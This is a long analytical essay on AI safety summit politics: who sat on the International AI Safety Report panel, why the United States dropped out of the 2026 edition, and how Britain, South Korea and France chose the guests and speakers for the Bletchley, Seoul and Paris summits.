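| United Kingdom | Angela McLean | Chris Johnson | Chris Johnson | Chris Johnson |
| United States | Saif Khan | Saif Khan | Abby Warren | No nominee |

The names for 2026 come from the author list of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which does not match people to countries. The Australian government's page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) confirms Zhu, a research director at the national science agency, CSIRO, for Australia. Collas, McLysaght and Aguirre are the only names left for France, Ireland and the Philippines.

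The panel was otherwise stable. Of the 32 people on it in May 2024, 25 were on it in February 2026, including Kerema, who had been replaced for a time. Most governments kept the same person, even though the rules called for a review of membership after every summit and the summits' themes changed a good deal.

Some of the changes followed elections. Britain replaced McLean, the government-wide chief scientific adviser, with Johnson, the technology department's chief scientific adviser, in the months around Labour's victory in July 2024. Khan had served in the Biden administration, and a new administration would normally replace such an adviser. Warren's profession could mean that the US government now wanted someone to watch what the report might commit it to, but a job title is weak evidence of a government's intentions, and Italy had also sent a legal expert.

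### The United States and the 2026 edition

The United States did not back the 2026 edition. Bengio said at its release that the Americans had commented on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Commerce Department gave no public explanation.

The published documents show roughly when the change happened. The team released two shorter updates between the two full editions. The October 2025 update, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), *International AI Safety Report 2025*, described the panel as representing 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD. The November update, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), *International AI Safety Report 2025*, used the same words. By February 2026 there were 29 countries, and the list of nominating governments in Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) left out the United States. The figure of 30 may have counted seats rather than people, because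 Britain was also using it in July 2025, when two seats were empty, so it does not prove that Warren was still active in November.

The 2026 edition describes its panel as coming from "over 30 countries and international organisations". That is accurate, since the panel had 29 countries and three organisations, but a casual reader could easily miss that the United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, was no longer on it.

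It is unclear what signing would have meant, because each edition carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the governments that supported it. A government can show support only by letting its nominee's name appear or by having a minister write a foreword. A British minister wrote one each time, alongside a minister from the country about to hold a summit: South Korea in 2024, France in 2025 and India in 2026. The Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, used his foreword to call for fair access to computing power and data, in line with his summit's programme.

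The US government may have disliked the report's content or been avoiding international commitments in general. It had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement the month before. American scientists still took part, because Bengio appoints the writers and senior advisers himself. At least ten of the 33 writers and nine of the 24 senior advisers of the 2026 edition worked at American universities or research institutes. They included Stuart Russell, who has been a senior adviser to all three editions.

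### Whether the choice of chair set the emphasis

In November 2023, Britain picked a chair who had publicly warned of extinction and let him decide the report's scope, writers and wording. That choice could have settled the report's emphasis for years. If it did, one would expect complaints about the tone like Seoighe's.

Bengio's appointments give the suspicion some support. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun and, like Bengio, fears that AI could threaten humanity, became a senior adviser in time for the January 2025 edition. LeCun has not been a writer or senior adviser for any edition, but his job at Meta may explain this just as well as his opinions do. Another senior adviser, Pascale Fung, stopped contributing when she took a post at Meta, though the company reviewed drafts of both full editions.

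Other appointments suggest the opposite. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for his scepticism about claims made for AI, has advised on all three editions, and his frequent co-author Sayash Kapoor has written for the last two. Helen Margetts and Marietje Schaake, who had brought other concerns to Bletchley, have also been senior advisers from the start. The rules require the chair to draw on a broad range of views, and he seems to have done so, although the best-known sceptic is missing.

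Judging roughly by page counts, Bengio does not seem to have steered the report towards his own worries about loss of control over AI. That subject fills about ten of the 96 pages on risks in the first full edition, slightly fewer than the environment, and three pages of 27 in the interim report. Both editions also covered bias, privacy and copyright, which went well beyond the narrow scope Britain had announced at Bletchley. Both recorded disagreement among experts, and the interim report stated that there was no consensus on how likely the worst outcomes were.

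The 2026 edition is closer to the original British plan. It concentrates on "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and drops bias, the environment, privacy and copyright as separate subjects. Loss of control gets eight of the 52 pages on risks, one more than any other risk. In his foreword, Bengio explained that the team had narrowed the scope after extensive consultation. He thought careful analysis was most useful where uncertainty was high, and he wanted the report to complement the UN scientific panel, which he now also co-chairs. These are reasonable grounds, but the narrower scope moved the report towards the subjects that had worried him and his British hosts in 2023.

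The number of writers at British institutions rose from one of 16 in May 2024 to five of 29 in January 2025 and 11 of 33 in February 2026. The number at American institutions rose from nine to 14, then fell to 10. (These counts leave out Epoch AI, whose staff work in several countries.) Several of the British writers came from organisations that specialise in advanced AI, such as Apollo Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI, so the narrower scope may account for much of the increase. But a British secretariat recruits the writers, and it would naturally know British candidates best. If Britain has favoured its own nationals, it is more likely to have done so in recruiting writers than in choosing a Canadian chair.

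The safeguards against a one-sided chair rely mostly on disclosure. The report must identify its sources, its contributors' interests and the points on which experts disagree, and advisers can put their dissent on the record. But Bengio appoints the senior advisers who review the work and chairs the meetings of the panel that comments on it. An adviser who disagrees with the report's whole emphasis can do little more than record a dissent, as Seoighe did.

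In February 2024, Britain said in *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* that the report's rules drew on bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments have a much larger role in the IPCC. They elect its chair, approve its summary for policymakers line by line and, along with other organisations, nominate the experts who write its reports. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) attributes the IPCC's credibility to governments' deep involvement in choosing the experts and the scope. By that standard, letting one host government select the chair is a weakness.

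*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a summary of a workshop on estimating AI risks, notes that the need for consensus has exposed the IPCC to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk. IPCC reports have tended to understate how fast the climate would change, compared with the upper range of the models' projections. The workshop's participants expected an equivalent body for AI to face similar pressure. Under IPCC rules, the United States could have delayed the summary of the 2026 International AI Safety Report or bargained over its wording. Under Britain's rules, it could ask for its objections to be printed or leave its name off, but it could not block the report, which Bengio published on 3 February.

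## Seoul, May 2024: safety, innovation and inclusion on one programme

The interim edition of the safety report came out just before the second summit, which Britain and South Korea organised together. On 21 and 22 May 2024 the two governments ran a session for leaders and another for ministers. South Korea also held its own conference, the AI Global Forum, on the second day. The forum and the ministers' session took place on the same campus in Seoul, so we can compare the guests South Korea chose jointly with Britain to those it chose alone.

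### Who controlled the invitations

President Yoon Suk Yeol and Rishi Sunak chaired the leaders' session by video link. The next afternoon South Korea's science minister, Lee Jong-ho, and Michelle Donelan chaired the ministers' session at the Korea Institute of Science and Technology. The forum ran there from nine until six that day, with a morning roundtable and afternoon expert sessions, according to The Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*.

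The guest list for the joint sessions was based on Britain's. *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the American think tank CSIS, describes it as the same invitation list. The Asia Business Daily's *Presidential Office* reports that an official in Yoon's office, explaining why China was not invited to the leaders' session, said the discussion of invitations had mainly involved those who attended Bletchley. China did accept an invitation to the ministers' session, according to Son's (2024) *AI Seoul Summit to discuss ways to make AI equitable*.

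The forum was a South Korean initiative. Bawaba AI reported that Yoon proposed it in a speech to the UN General Assembly in September 2023. That was before the Bletchley summit, so the forum did not begin as a response to complaints about the British guest list.

Neither government appears to have published criteria for choosing academics or campaigners, or to have said which of them made the final decision on the joint list. Bletchley had at least a loose selection test, but for Seoul the names and the programmes are almost the only evidence of what the hosts wanted.

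### The leaders' session: Bletchley's second day, plus Samsung and Naver

The Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon* names eleven people who joined the leaders from outside governments and international organisations. They were Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Arthur Mensch of Mistral, Elon Musk of xAI, Anna Makanju of OpenAI, Brad Smith of Microsoft, David Zapolski of Amazon, Nick Clegg of Meta, Lee Jae-yong of Samsung, Lee Hae-jin of Naver, and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google who now runs a foundation. Hassabis, Amodei and Mensch have research backgrounds but took part as heads of companies, and none of the eleven was a university scientist.

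Britain had already invited most of this list to Bletchley. Eight of the nine AI developers invited to Bletchley's second day had someone at the leaders' session in Seoul. The ninth, Inflection AI, had lost its founders and most of its staff to Microsoft in March. The new participants were Schmidt and the two Korean companies.

That is fairly good evidence that South Korea was promoting national champions. It put two of its own developers in the session, alongside Kamala Harris and Emmanuel Macron, whereas Britain had put no British-owned developer in the equivalent one. A day earlier, Yoon's science adviser, Park Sang-wook, had said that the summit would help the country become one of the world's top three AI powers. Both companies had been at Bletchley and train their own language models, which might also explain their places, but other companies that met both conditions, such as Cohere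 and Tencent, were not included in the session.

The guests' opinions explain much less about who was invited. Hassabis and Amodei had signed the extinction statement, while Clegg had argued the optimists' case at Bletchley and Mistral favoured releasing models openly. According to the UK government's page *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), industry leaders would report on how they were keeping their models safe, as they had promised at Bletchley. The organisers needed the companies there for those reports, whatever their executives thought about extinction.

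### The ministers' session

It is harder to tell who spoke to the ministers. The programme, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), lists the chairs and topics but no other speakers, and the published list of participants names only organisations. The Asia Business Daily's *Promoting Low-Power AI Semiconductors"… 'Seoul Ministerial Statement' Adopted* reports that 22 people from companies, academia and civil society were present.

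One of the speakers was Brian Tse, chief executive of the Beijing safety group Concordia AI, who had also been a guest at Bletchley. Concordia AI published his remarks. Bengio may well have spoken too, since his institute, Mila, is on the participant list and the ministers discussed his interim report. The Chinese Academy of Sciences is also listed and may have sent Yi Zeng again.

The first half of the session covered safety institutes and the risks of frontier models, and the second half covered energy use, jobs, misinformation and bias. Several of these subjects had been outside Bletchley's official focus, so the agenda had widened in the joint sessions as well as in the forum.

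### The forum's speakers

Andrew Ng and Marc Raibert gave the forum's keynotes, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Commitment to Responsible AI Development*. Ng is an American computer scientist who teaches at Stanford and runs an investment firm for AI start-ups. Raibert, also American, founded the robotics company Boston Dynamics, which the Korean carmaker Hyundai has controlled since 2021. He spoke about robots that would one day help elderly and disabled people at home.

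Ng had doubted the more dramatic warnings about AI for years. In 2015 he compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. In Seoul he argued that governments should regulate applications such as medical devices and political deepfakes, not the underlying technology. In remarks quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *AI Scholar Professor Andrew Ng*, he said that regulating the technology would slow its development.

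This was close to the Korean government's own position. The science ministry had defended the lack of penalties in the country's draft AI law by saying that excessive regulation could hold back industry. Six Korean civil society groups quoted and criticised this defence in a joint statement, Minbyun's *인공지능의 위험성으로부터 시민의 안전과 인권을 보호하기 위한 견고한 국제규범을 마련할 것을* (2024). (Minbyun is an association of progressive lawyers.) The government's main academic speaker therefore shared its view, but Ng is also one of the best-known teachers of machine learning in the world, and the government could have picked him for the opening ceremony because of his fame alone.

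Geoffrey Hinton, who shares Bengio's fears, told Reuters that he had declined an invitation because an injury made it difficult to fly, according to a report carried by BusinessWorld. The leaders met by video, so the invitation was presumably for the ministers' session or the forum. If it was for the forum, South Korea wanted both Hinton and Ng, which would suggest that it chose speakers more for their fame than for their opinions. If it was for the ministers' session, Britain may have chosen him.

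Only some of the other forum speakers are known. The Asia Business Daily's *Global AI Experts Unite* quotes six people from the first expert session, on digital rights. Five worked in South Korea: Yeom Jae-ho, president of Taejae University; Ha Jung-woo, who ran Naver Cloud's AI research; a vice minister; the head of the software industry association; and a policy manager at Amazon's Korean cloud business. The sixth was a Polish digital official. They talked about privacy, watermarks and teenagers' phone use, and several praised or promoted the South Korean government's Digital Rights Charter.

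Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, spoke on two panels in Seoul, one on safety and one on access to AI. These were probably forum panels, since Oxford is not on the list for the joint sessions. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024), he called for AI developers and suppliers of computing power to report to an international regime. This is much closer to regulating the technology than Ng would have wanted. South Korea gave Ng the more prominent slot, but it evidently did not choose every speaker because they agreed with its science ministry.

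Compared with speakers at the joint sessions, the forum's known speakers were more often Korean and less often worked for the leading AI developers, and they talked mostly about uses of AI and its present harms. Without a full programme, it is impossible to tell how far the remaining panels followed this pattern.

### What happened to the Bletchley guest list

The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), last updated three weeks after the event, lists the participants in the joint sessions. The list is much shorter than the one for Bletchley.

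| Entries | Bletchley | Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| Governments, including the hosts | 28 | 20 |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 | 3 |
| Companies and industry bodies | 40 | 18 |
| Academia and civil society | 46 | 9 |
| British entries in the last two rows | 21 | 1 |
| Korean entries in the last two rows | 2 | 6 |

Concordia AI counts ten academic and civil society groups. The difference may be due to the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which Britain counted as academic at Bletchley but which appears among the companies for Seoul.

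Four of the six new names on the Seoul list were Korean. LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Seoul National University and the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST) joined Samsung and Naver, which had been the only Korean entries outside government at Bletchley. Seoul National University and KAIST were the only universities on the list. The other newcomers were the Emirati company G42 and Humane Intelligence, an American non-profit that audits AI systems.

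British organisations made up 24% of the non-government entries at Bletchley, and Korean ones made up 22% at Seoul. Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit, but only the Ada Lovelace Institute remained of its 21 entries at Bletchley. The advantage seems to go to the country where the summit takes place, perhaps because local guests are cheap to invite and awkward to leave out.

Two more Korean companies, KT and Kakao, appeared only at the forum. There they joined the other four Korean companies and eight foreign ones in signing the Seoul AI Business Pledge, a voluntary promise to develop AI responsibly and share its benefits, according to The Korea Times' *Global tech giants call for responsible AI development at Seoul forum* (2024). South Korea had two companies at Bletchley, four in the sessions it ran with Britain and six at the forum, which it ran alone.

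The cuts affected universities, campaigners and small companies most. Only seven of the 46 academic and civil society entries from Bletchley returned, counting the Abu Dhabi institute. Stanford, Berkeley, Oxford and the Alan Turing Institute were absent. So were the specialist safety firms Apollo Research and Conjecture, Hugging Face, which hosts open models, and Stability AI. Nearly all the leading American developers returned.

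By the classification used for Bletchley, four of the twelve groups concerned mainly with catastrophic risk returned for Seoul, but only one of the ten concerned mainly with present harms did. The addition of Humane Intelligence brought the number of present-harms groups to two. CEPA's Anda Bologa later described Seoul as the summit that moved beyond frontier labs to how countries use AI across the economy. That is a fair description of the agenda, which had widened towards present harms, but the people who specialised in those harms had lost most of their places.

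Some absences were voluntary. Mozilla's Linda Griffin told Reuters that her organisation had no specific reason for staying away but was concentrating on Paris. The summit was also planned as a smaller, interim meeting before a larger one in France. When places are scarce, organisers may keep the companies whose signatures they need. In Seoul, 16 companies signed safety commitments on the first day.

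Eight governments that were at Bletchley are also missing from the list: Brazil, Indonesia, Ireland, Israel, Kenya, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Nigeria. Rwanda was the only African country left, and no Latin American country was on it. The Asia Business Daily counted 21 delegations at the ministers' session but 28 countries supporting the final statement, so some governments probably supported it without sending anyone. Son reported a Korean official's view that developed countries at the summit would discuss how AI could spread in the Global South. Inclusion was on the programme but had little effect on who was invited to the joint sessions.

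### The complaint about who was missing

The six Korean groups had made roughly this argument the day before the summit. They wanted developing countries and marginalised people to take part in governing AI instead of being treated as beneficiaries or customers. They also complained that the official website did not properly disclose the participants, and that groups critical of the government's AI policy "were not even invited".

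Foreign critics made similar points afterwards in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*, where technical experts and campaigners worried that narrow corporate interests dominated AI safety. Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which had a place, said the lack of trade unions and civil society at Bletchley had "not necessarily been remedied". The list includes no unions, which supports his point. Eleanor Lightbody, who runs the legal AI company Luminance, wanted more start-ups.

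But the complaint about a narrow focus on safety had softened. Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data, which had helped coordinate the open letter before Bletchley, thought the main advance at Seoul was that the discussion covered more known harms. Ima Bello of the Future of Life Institute, by contrast, valued the summits as the only international forum where AI safety dominated the agenda. Both still worried about the influence of companies.

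Besides objecting to the guest list, Cantwell-Corn argued that companies shape what academics learn to regard as important, because they pay for much academic research on AI and control the computing power it needs. If he is right, replacing a few executives with professors would have made less difference than it might appear. He proposed public funding for independent experts.

Another criticism came from Mia Leslie, writing for the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research body, after she attended a London discussion of the summit. Her *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit* said that companies had sent lawyers instead of chief executives and that civil society was barely represented. The claim about chief executives does not fit the leaders' session, where Hassabis, Amodei, Mensch and Musk all took part, though it may be true of the people who travelled to Seoul.

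Some of the invited guests agreed with the critics. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Humane Intelligence, told AFP that very few people and organisations built AI and profited from it. In The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said he had asked everyone he met at the summit what safety meant and got a different answer each time. He did not think companies could reach a consensus alone, and doubted it would be correct if they did.

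The organisers do not seem to have answered the complaint directly, and neither government explained why so few stakeholders had been included in the Seoul discussions. Before the summit, Yoon's office had said civil society and experts would take part in the forum, and the declaration the leaders adopted on the first day promised to "actively" include a wide range of stakeholders in discussions of AI.

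## Paris, February 2025: French scientists, a new keynote speaker and a larger crowd

France began choosing AI experts before it had a summit to plan. On 19 September 2023, six weeks before Bletchley, the government appointed an Artificial Intelligence Commission to advise it on national strategy. Its co-chairs were the economist Philippe Aghion and Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure, a leading Paris university. Macron later made Bouverot his special envoy for the Paris summit of February 2025. By then she had met weekly for about six months with some of the best-known people in French AI, several of whom later appeared on the summit's programmes.

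### The French AI commission

The commission's fifteen members, counting the chairs, served in a personal capacity. They included LeCun, Arthur Mensch of Mistral, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, the former digital minister Cédric O and a trade unionist, Franca Salis-Madinier. None was known mainly for work on catastrophic risk. CASD's *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »* records that Élisabeth Borne, then prime minister, wanted people from several sectors who would "help make France a country at the forefront of the AI revolution".

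The Artificial Intelligence Commission discussed extinction in a single sentence of its English summary, *Our AI* (2024). "Contrary to the horror scenarios put forward by some", it wrote, today's AI systems will not lead to the end of humanity. This claim is narrower than its tone suggests, because even Bengio's warnings about extinction concerned later systems. On later systems, the commission advised France not to underestimate AI in the long run or overestimate it in the short run.

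The members were more worried that a few American companies would dominate the market and that France would fall behind. They asked for €5 billion a year in public investment for five years, more computing power on French soil and support for open models, which they thought could also make AI more secure. They also proposed a World AI Organisation that would set binding standards, and an international fund for public-interest AI with an annual budget of €500 million.

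At least seven of the fifteen had a role in the summit week:

- Bouverot organised the summit and opened its science conference.
- Aghion, LeCun and Barral spoke at the conference.
- Alexandra Bensamoun and Isabelle Ryl sat on its scientific committee.
- Mensch spoke at the main summit in the Grand Palais.

Some overlap was to be expected, since any French committee on AI would draw on the same fairly small group. But the summit also took up the commission's ideas. Bouverot announced a public-interest foundation for the summit that aimed to raise €2.5 billion over five years, or €500 million a year, the same amount the commission had suggested. This makes it harder to judge whether France chose experts who agreed with it, because LeCun agreed with the French position partly as a result of having helped to write it.

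### Who chose for each part of the week

Five days before the summit, Bouverot told the French parliament's foreign affairs committee that far more people wanted to attend than the Grand Palais could hold. She therefore spread the guests over a week with about a hundred events, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2025). Different people chose the guests for different events.

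| Part of the week | Date | Who organised or chose | Scientists known to have taken part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner at the Élysée Palace | 5 February | Macron's office | LeCun, Francis Bach, Bernhard Schölkopf and 18 others |
| Science conference, Institut Polytechnique de Paris | 6–7 February | A scientific committee of ten, all with posts at French institutions | LeCun, Bengio, Michael Jordan and many others |
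| Main summit, Grand Palais | 10–11 February | France, with India as co-chair | Fei-Fei Li, who gave the opening speech |
| Side events | Spread over about ten days | The French government for some, independent groups for others | Bengio, Russell |

There was also a weekend on culture, and a business day at Station F, a Paris centre for start-ups.

Preparations for the main summit had run for about a year in five work tracks: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Bouverot answered to parliament for the programme. A far-right deputy asked whether the word "efficient" in the title of a round table was linked to Elon Musk's new department in Washington. Bouverot replied that the titles dated from well before the previous two weeks and had nothing to do with politics.

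She said the government wanted the summit to make AI more concrete, with examples from health, industry, climate and education. It also had a "clear" economic objective, to put France and Europe on the world map of AI, and France was betting on open-source models and its own talent. She also called the summit an occasion to promote French solutions and companies. Clara Chappaz, the digital minister, went further, telling AFP that Paris should become "the global capital of AI", The Standard reported.

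France announced in advance that it would use the summit to promote itself, which Britain and South Korea had done more discreetly. Macron urged people to use European AI products such as Mistral's, and Mensch had a speaking slot at the Grand Palais beside the head of Google. This is among the clearest examples from these summits of a government promoting a national champion, though the evidence is less clear for scientists.

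### The science conference

Michael Jordan and Eric Moulines chaired the conference. Jordan is an American who works on machine learning at Berkeley and at Inria, the French computing institute, and Moulines is at the École polytechnique. Institut Polytechnique de Paris' *AI, Science and Society* site lists the ten members of the scientific committee, including both chairs. Jordan was the only member who also had a post outside France. The committee presumably chose the speakers, but the organisers gave no criteria.

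Institut Polytechnique de Paris' *AI Action Summit Conference* announcement describes the event as a way to strengthen France's position in AI research and show off the work of Inria, the national research centre CNRS and the country's new AI clusters.

Institut Polytechnique de Paris' *Science Sheds Light on the Debate at the AI Action Summit* (2025) reports 94 speakers, nine keynotes and more than 3,800 participants, including three French ministers. Before the event, the institute advertised 20 of the speakers by name and employer. The table sorts these 20 by where their employer is headquartered, using the first employer listed for people with several.

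| Country of employer | Number | Speakers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 7 | Danielle Allen, Erik Brynjolfsson, Emmanuel Candès, David Cox, Michael Jordan, Yann LeCun, Asuman Özdağlar |
| United Kingdom | 4 | Joëlle Barral, Karim Beguir, Wendy Hall, Alison Noble |
| France | 3 | Philippe Aghion, Francis Bach, Stéphane Mallat |
| Germany | 3 | Iryna Gurevych, Lynn Kaack, Bernhard Schölkopf |
| Canada | 1 | Yoshua Bengio |
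| Sweden | 1 | Ricardo Vinuesa |
| United Arab Emirates | 1 | Eric Xing |

Only three of the 20 worked mainly in France, but at least six were French: Aghion, Bach, Barral, Candès, LeCun and Mallat. Half of those six had made their careers at American universities or worked for American-owned companies. A conference meant to display French excellence relied a good deal on people France had trained and then lost to American employers, most famously LeCun. The French share of all 94 speakers was probably higher, because many of the less famous symposium speakers came from French institutions.

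No one on the list of 20 worked for an institution in China, Latin America or India, although India co-chaired the summit. The scientists France advertised came from a narrower range of countries than the governments it invited.

Sixteen of the 20 worked only for universities or research institutes, whereas no university scientist had joined the leaders' session in Seoul. Barral worked for Google DeepMind, Beguir for InstaDeep and Cox for IBM, while LeCun divided his time between Meta and New York University.

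The advance programme had eight symposiums. Four were about how the technology works: generative AI, foundation models, large language models and the mathematics of machine learning. Three were about sustainability, health and education. The eighth, "The road to trustworthy AI", covered bias, fairness, transparency and privacy, according to École polytechnique's *AI Summit* (2025). Loss of control over advanced systems, one of the two official subjects at Bletchley, had no symposium of its own.

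Bengio and Nuria Oliver, who directs a research institute in Alicante, presented the International AI Safety Report in a plenary session on the second afternoon. Bengio had published the report about a week earlier. ELLIS (2025), a network of European machine-learning researchers, mentions the session in its account. Institut Polytechnique's own summary of the highlights describes the contributions of 13 speakers but does not mention Bengio or the report.

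According to that summary, the speakers broadly agreed that artificial general intelligence, a machine that matches people across most tasks, did not yet exist and, as usually defined, might never exist. Most favoured open-source AI. Allen, a political philosopher at Harvard, said that "we must go beyond mere AI safety" and ask how AI could strengthen democracy. Jordan wanted governments to regulate the behaviour of whole social and technical systems rather than the underlying algorithms. Andrew Ng had made a similar argument in Seoul.

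The French government would have liked most of this, but it may not have arranged it. Jordan himself has long been interested in treating AI as a matter of economics and many interacting agents. The conference's framing text, reproduced on GWU Competition Lab's *AI, Science and Society* page, starts from the same idea, that intelligence is social and that calling machines "human-like" oversimplifies it. A chair who thinks this way would probably give little time to the idea of a single runaway machine, whatever his hosts wanted. The government may have influenced the conference mostly by working with institutions likely to pick someone like Jordan.

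### Macron's dinner

On the evening before the conference, Macron had dinner with LeCun and 20 other prominent researchers, the Élysée told AFP. He had more direct control over this dinner than over any other part of the week. ELLIS names three of the guests: LeCun, Bach and its own president, Schölkopf, who works at a Max Planck Institute in Germany. All three spoke at the conference over the next two days, so the dinner may have been largely a reception for its leading speakers.

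LeCun is the only guest AFP named, which suggests that the Élysée, or at least the reporters, thought his presence was the part worth publicising. Because the other 18 guests are unnamed, the dinner is poor evidence of whom Macron left out. Bengio was one of the speakers and could well have been among them.

Li said later that Macron had invited her to a dinner as well, but she did not give the date. It may have been a different dinner, since the Élysée also held an event on 10 February, the first evening of the summit. *Three Fallacies* (Nelson, 2025) contains the text of a speech that Alondra Nelson, a scholar at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, gave there. She told the guests that media, politics and business had all absorbed mistaken ideas about AI.

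### Li's speech, LeCun's views and what France wanted

Fei-Fei Li gave the opening speech at the Grand Palais. Less than two months earlier, the United States had picked her and LeCun to brief the UN Security Council.

Shortly before the summit, Li had published three principles for AI policy, the first of which was that it should rest on "science, not science fiction". Kowatek's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li says AI policy must be based on science*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, explains that she wanted policymakers to deal with AI as it is and ignore grand scenarios, "whether utopia or apocalypse". She pointed out that chatbots have no intentions, free will or consciousness. After the summit, she repeated the phrase in an interview for Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025) and added that governments should be pragmatic, with guardrails that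 still protect innovation.

Bouverot had drawn the same contrast a few days earlier. She told the deputies that the more people try AI, the more they see that it is a concrete tool and not science fiction. She later thanked one of them for noticing that the debate had moved from science fiction to real cases.

This does not quite prove that France chose Li for her views. She already had the invitation, or nearly had it, when she published the principles, and she may have adapted her message to her host. Her doubts about extinction do seem to go further back. Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *AI is at an inflection point, Fei-Fei Li says* quotes her as respecting the existential worry but finding misinformation, job disruption, bias and loss of privacy more urgent, but the piece is undated, so it cannot confirm this. Still, France had about seven weeks before the summit to read what she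 told the Security Council, and nobody who followed her work would have expected her to open the summit with a warning about extinction.

Li's views closely matched two of France's three aims. On open models, she told the delegates that open-source communities and the public sector should play a critical role alongside large companies, according to Kowatek's *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li warns policymakers*. On investment, she wanted "far healthier and more vibrant AI ecosystems", with money for universities as well as industry. The French commission had asked the government to double the resources of public AI research. Her views matched the third aim, faster adoption, less closely. She talked about the good AI could do in medicine, farming and schools, but her complaint that resources were concentrated in a few companies was awkward at a summit that had invited the heads of those companies and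 was asking for their money.

LeCun's views fitted all three. He had already publicly dismissed the existential threat before the commission existed. Meta released its models openly and had one of its research labs in Paris. At the conference he argued that current machine learning is limited and that the field needs systems that build a real picture of the world. This scientific opinion has many critics, but it is convenient for a country trying to catch up. If the leading American approach will reach its limits, a late starter has lost less than it seems and has less reason to slow adoption for fear of what the present systems might become.

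In LeCun's case, though, the three explanations are impossible to separate, because he is French, is one of the most celebrated AI scientists alive, and agreed with his hosts. Li is a better test because she isn't French. If nationality had been decisive, LeCun would have been the obvious choice to open the summit. France instead gave the week's most visible scientific slot to Li, an American, so the remaining explanations are her fame, her views, and perhaps the wish to have a respected American on stage when relations with Washington were difficult.

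Comparing Li with Bengio also supports the idea that views influenced the choice of opening speaker. Bengio was at least as eminent as Li, spoke French, had just published a report with a foreword by a French minister, and was in Paris all week, but he did not open the summit.

### Where the safety researchers were

The agenda formally included safety as part of the track on trust in AI, but how much it was discussed at the Grand Palais is disputed. *Paris AI Action Summit* (2025), an analysis by the Washington advisory firm DGA Group, reports that the organisers removed panels on AI safety from the official programme at the last minute and that a panel on Bengio's report ended up at a side event. The firm gives no source for either claim. The second is only partly right, or refers to a different session, because the report also had its plenary at the science conference, an official part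 of the summit. But that conference took place on a campus outside Paris, three days before the heads of government arrived.

Laura Caroli gives a similar account in CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. She found that safety had all but vanished from the official documents and that leaders played it down in their speeches. She described Bengio as "omnipresent" at the side events. Many of the companies that made safety commitments in Seoul had since kept them by writing frameworks for managing severe risks, but in Paris they showed new products, and none presented its framework on stage.

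The largest gathering on safety that week was a separate conference held by the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, founded the year before. AFP expected Geoffrey Hinton, the economist Joseph Stiglitz and the journalist Maria Ressa, all Nobel laureates, to attend. Russell also spoke at side events, which covered more than extinction. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, left them with the impression that safety researchers were taking present-day harms seriously and had moved beyond hypothetical ones.

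The French government helped to bring Bengio to Paris and did not keep other safety researchers out, but it put them where ministers and chief executives would have to make an effort to hear them.

Bengio wrote on X that AI posed major risks that leaders needed to take much more seriously, and that the summit had missed the opportunity. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for more focus and urgency at the next one. Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist who took part in a panel on democracy that week, said the summit treated safety as an "afterthought" and thought the timing was bad because the companies themselves were predicting rapid progress.

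Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, who had chaired a session at Bletchley, was less troubled. In Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*, she said she was confident that the important safety discussions were taking place even if the official results were thin. Rojas (2025) reported in *U.S. Vice President JD Vance to attend French AI summit* that Bouverot had promised a tone that was "neither catastrophising, nor naive". The speeches at the Grand Palais were better at avoiding catastrophism than naivety. Sundar Pichai of Google told the audience that the biggest risk could be missing out.

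### Were 950 of the 1,000 guests irrelevant?

A British official who attended the summit told DGA Group that France had invited 1,000 people, "950 of whom were irrelevant for dealing with the challenges posed by frontier models".

The total is about right. CSIS says more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended, roughly ten times as many people as at Bletchley. The 950 is obviously a figure of speech. The official was also anonymous and had a stake, since Britain had started the summits to deal with frontier risks. Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration, saying the text did not address the harder questions about national security.

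Even so, the remark has a point. A small meeting of specialists can negotiate about testing models, but a crowd of a thousand can mostly just listen to speeches. Caroli put it more mildly, writing that the summit's size made consensus much harder to reach. The size did help France attract investors, and Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI.

The official's test also assumes that the summits should focus on frontier models, which France was questioning. Most of the guests were irrelevant to those models only in the sense that they had come to discuss other subjects. The signatories of the open letter before Bletchley had wanted a broader agenda of this kind, and no trade union had been on the guest list there or for the joint sessions in Seoul. In Paris, Christy Hoffman, the general secretary of the international union federation UNI Global Union, had a speaking slot inside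 the Grand Palais and prepared a warning that AI could displace many millions of workers within five years.

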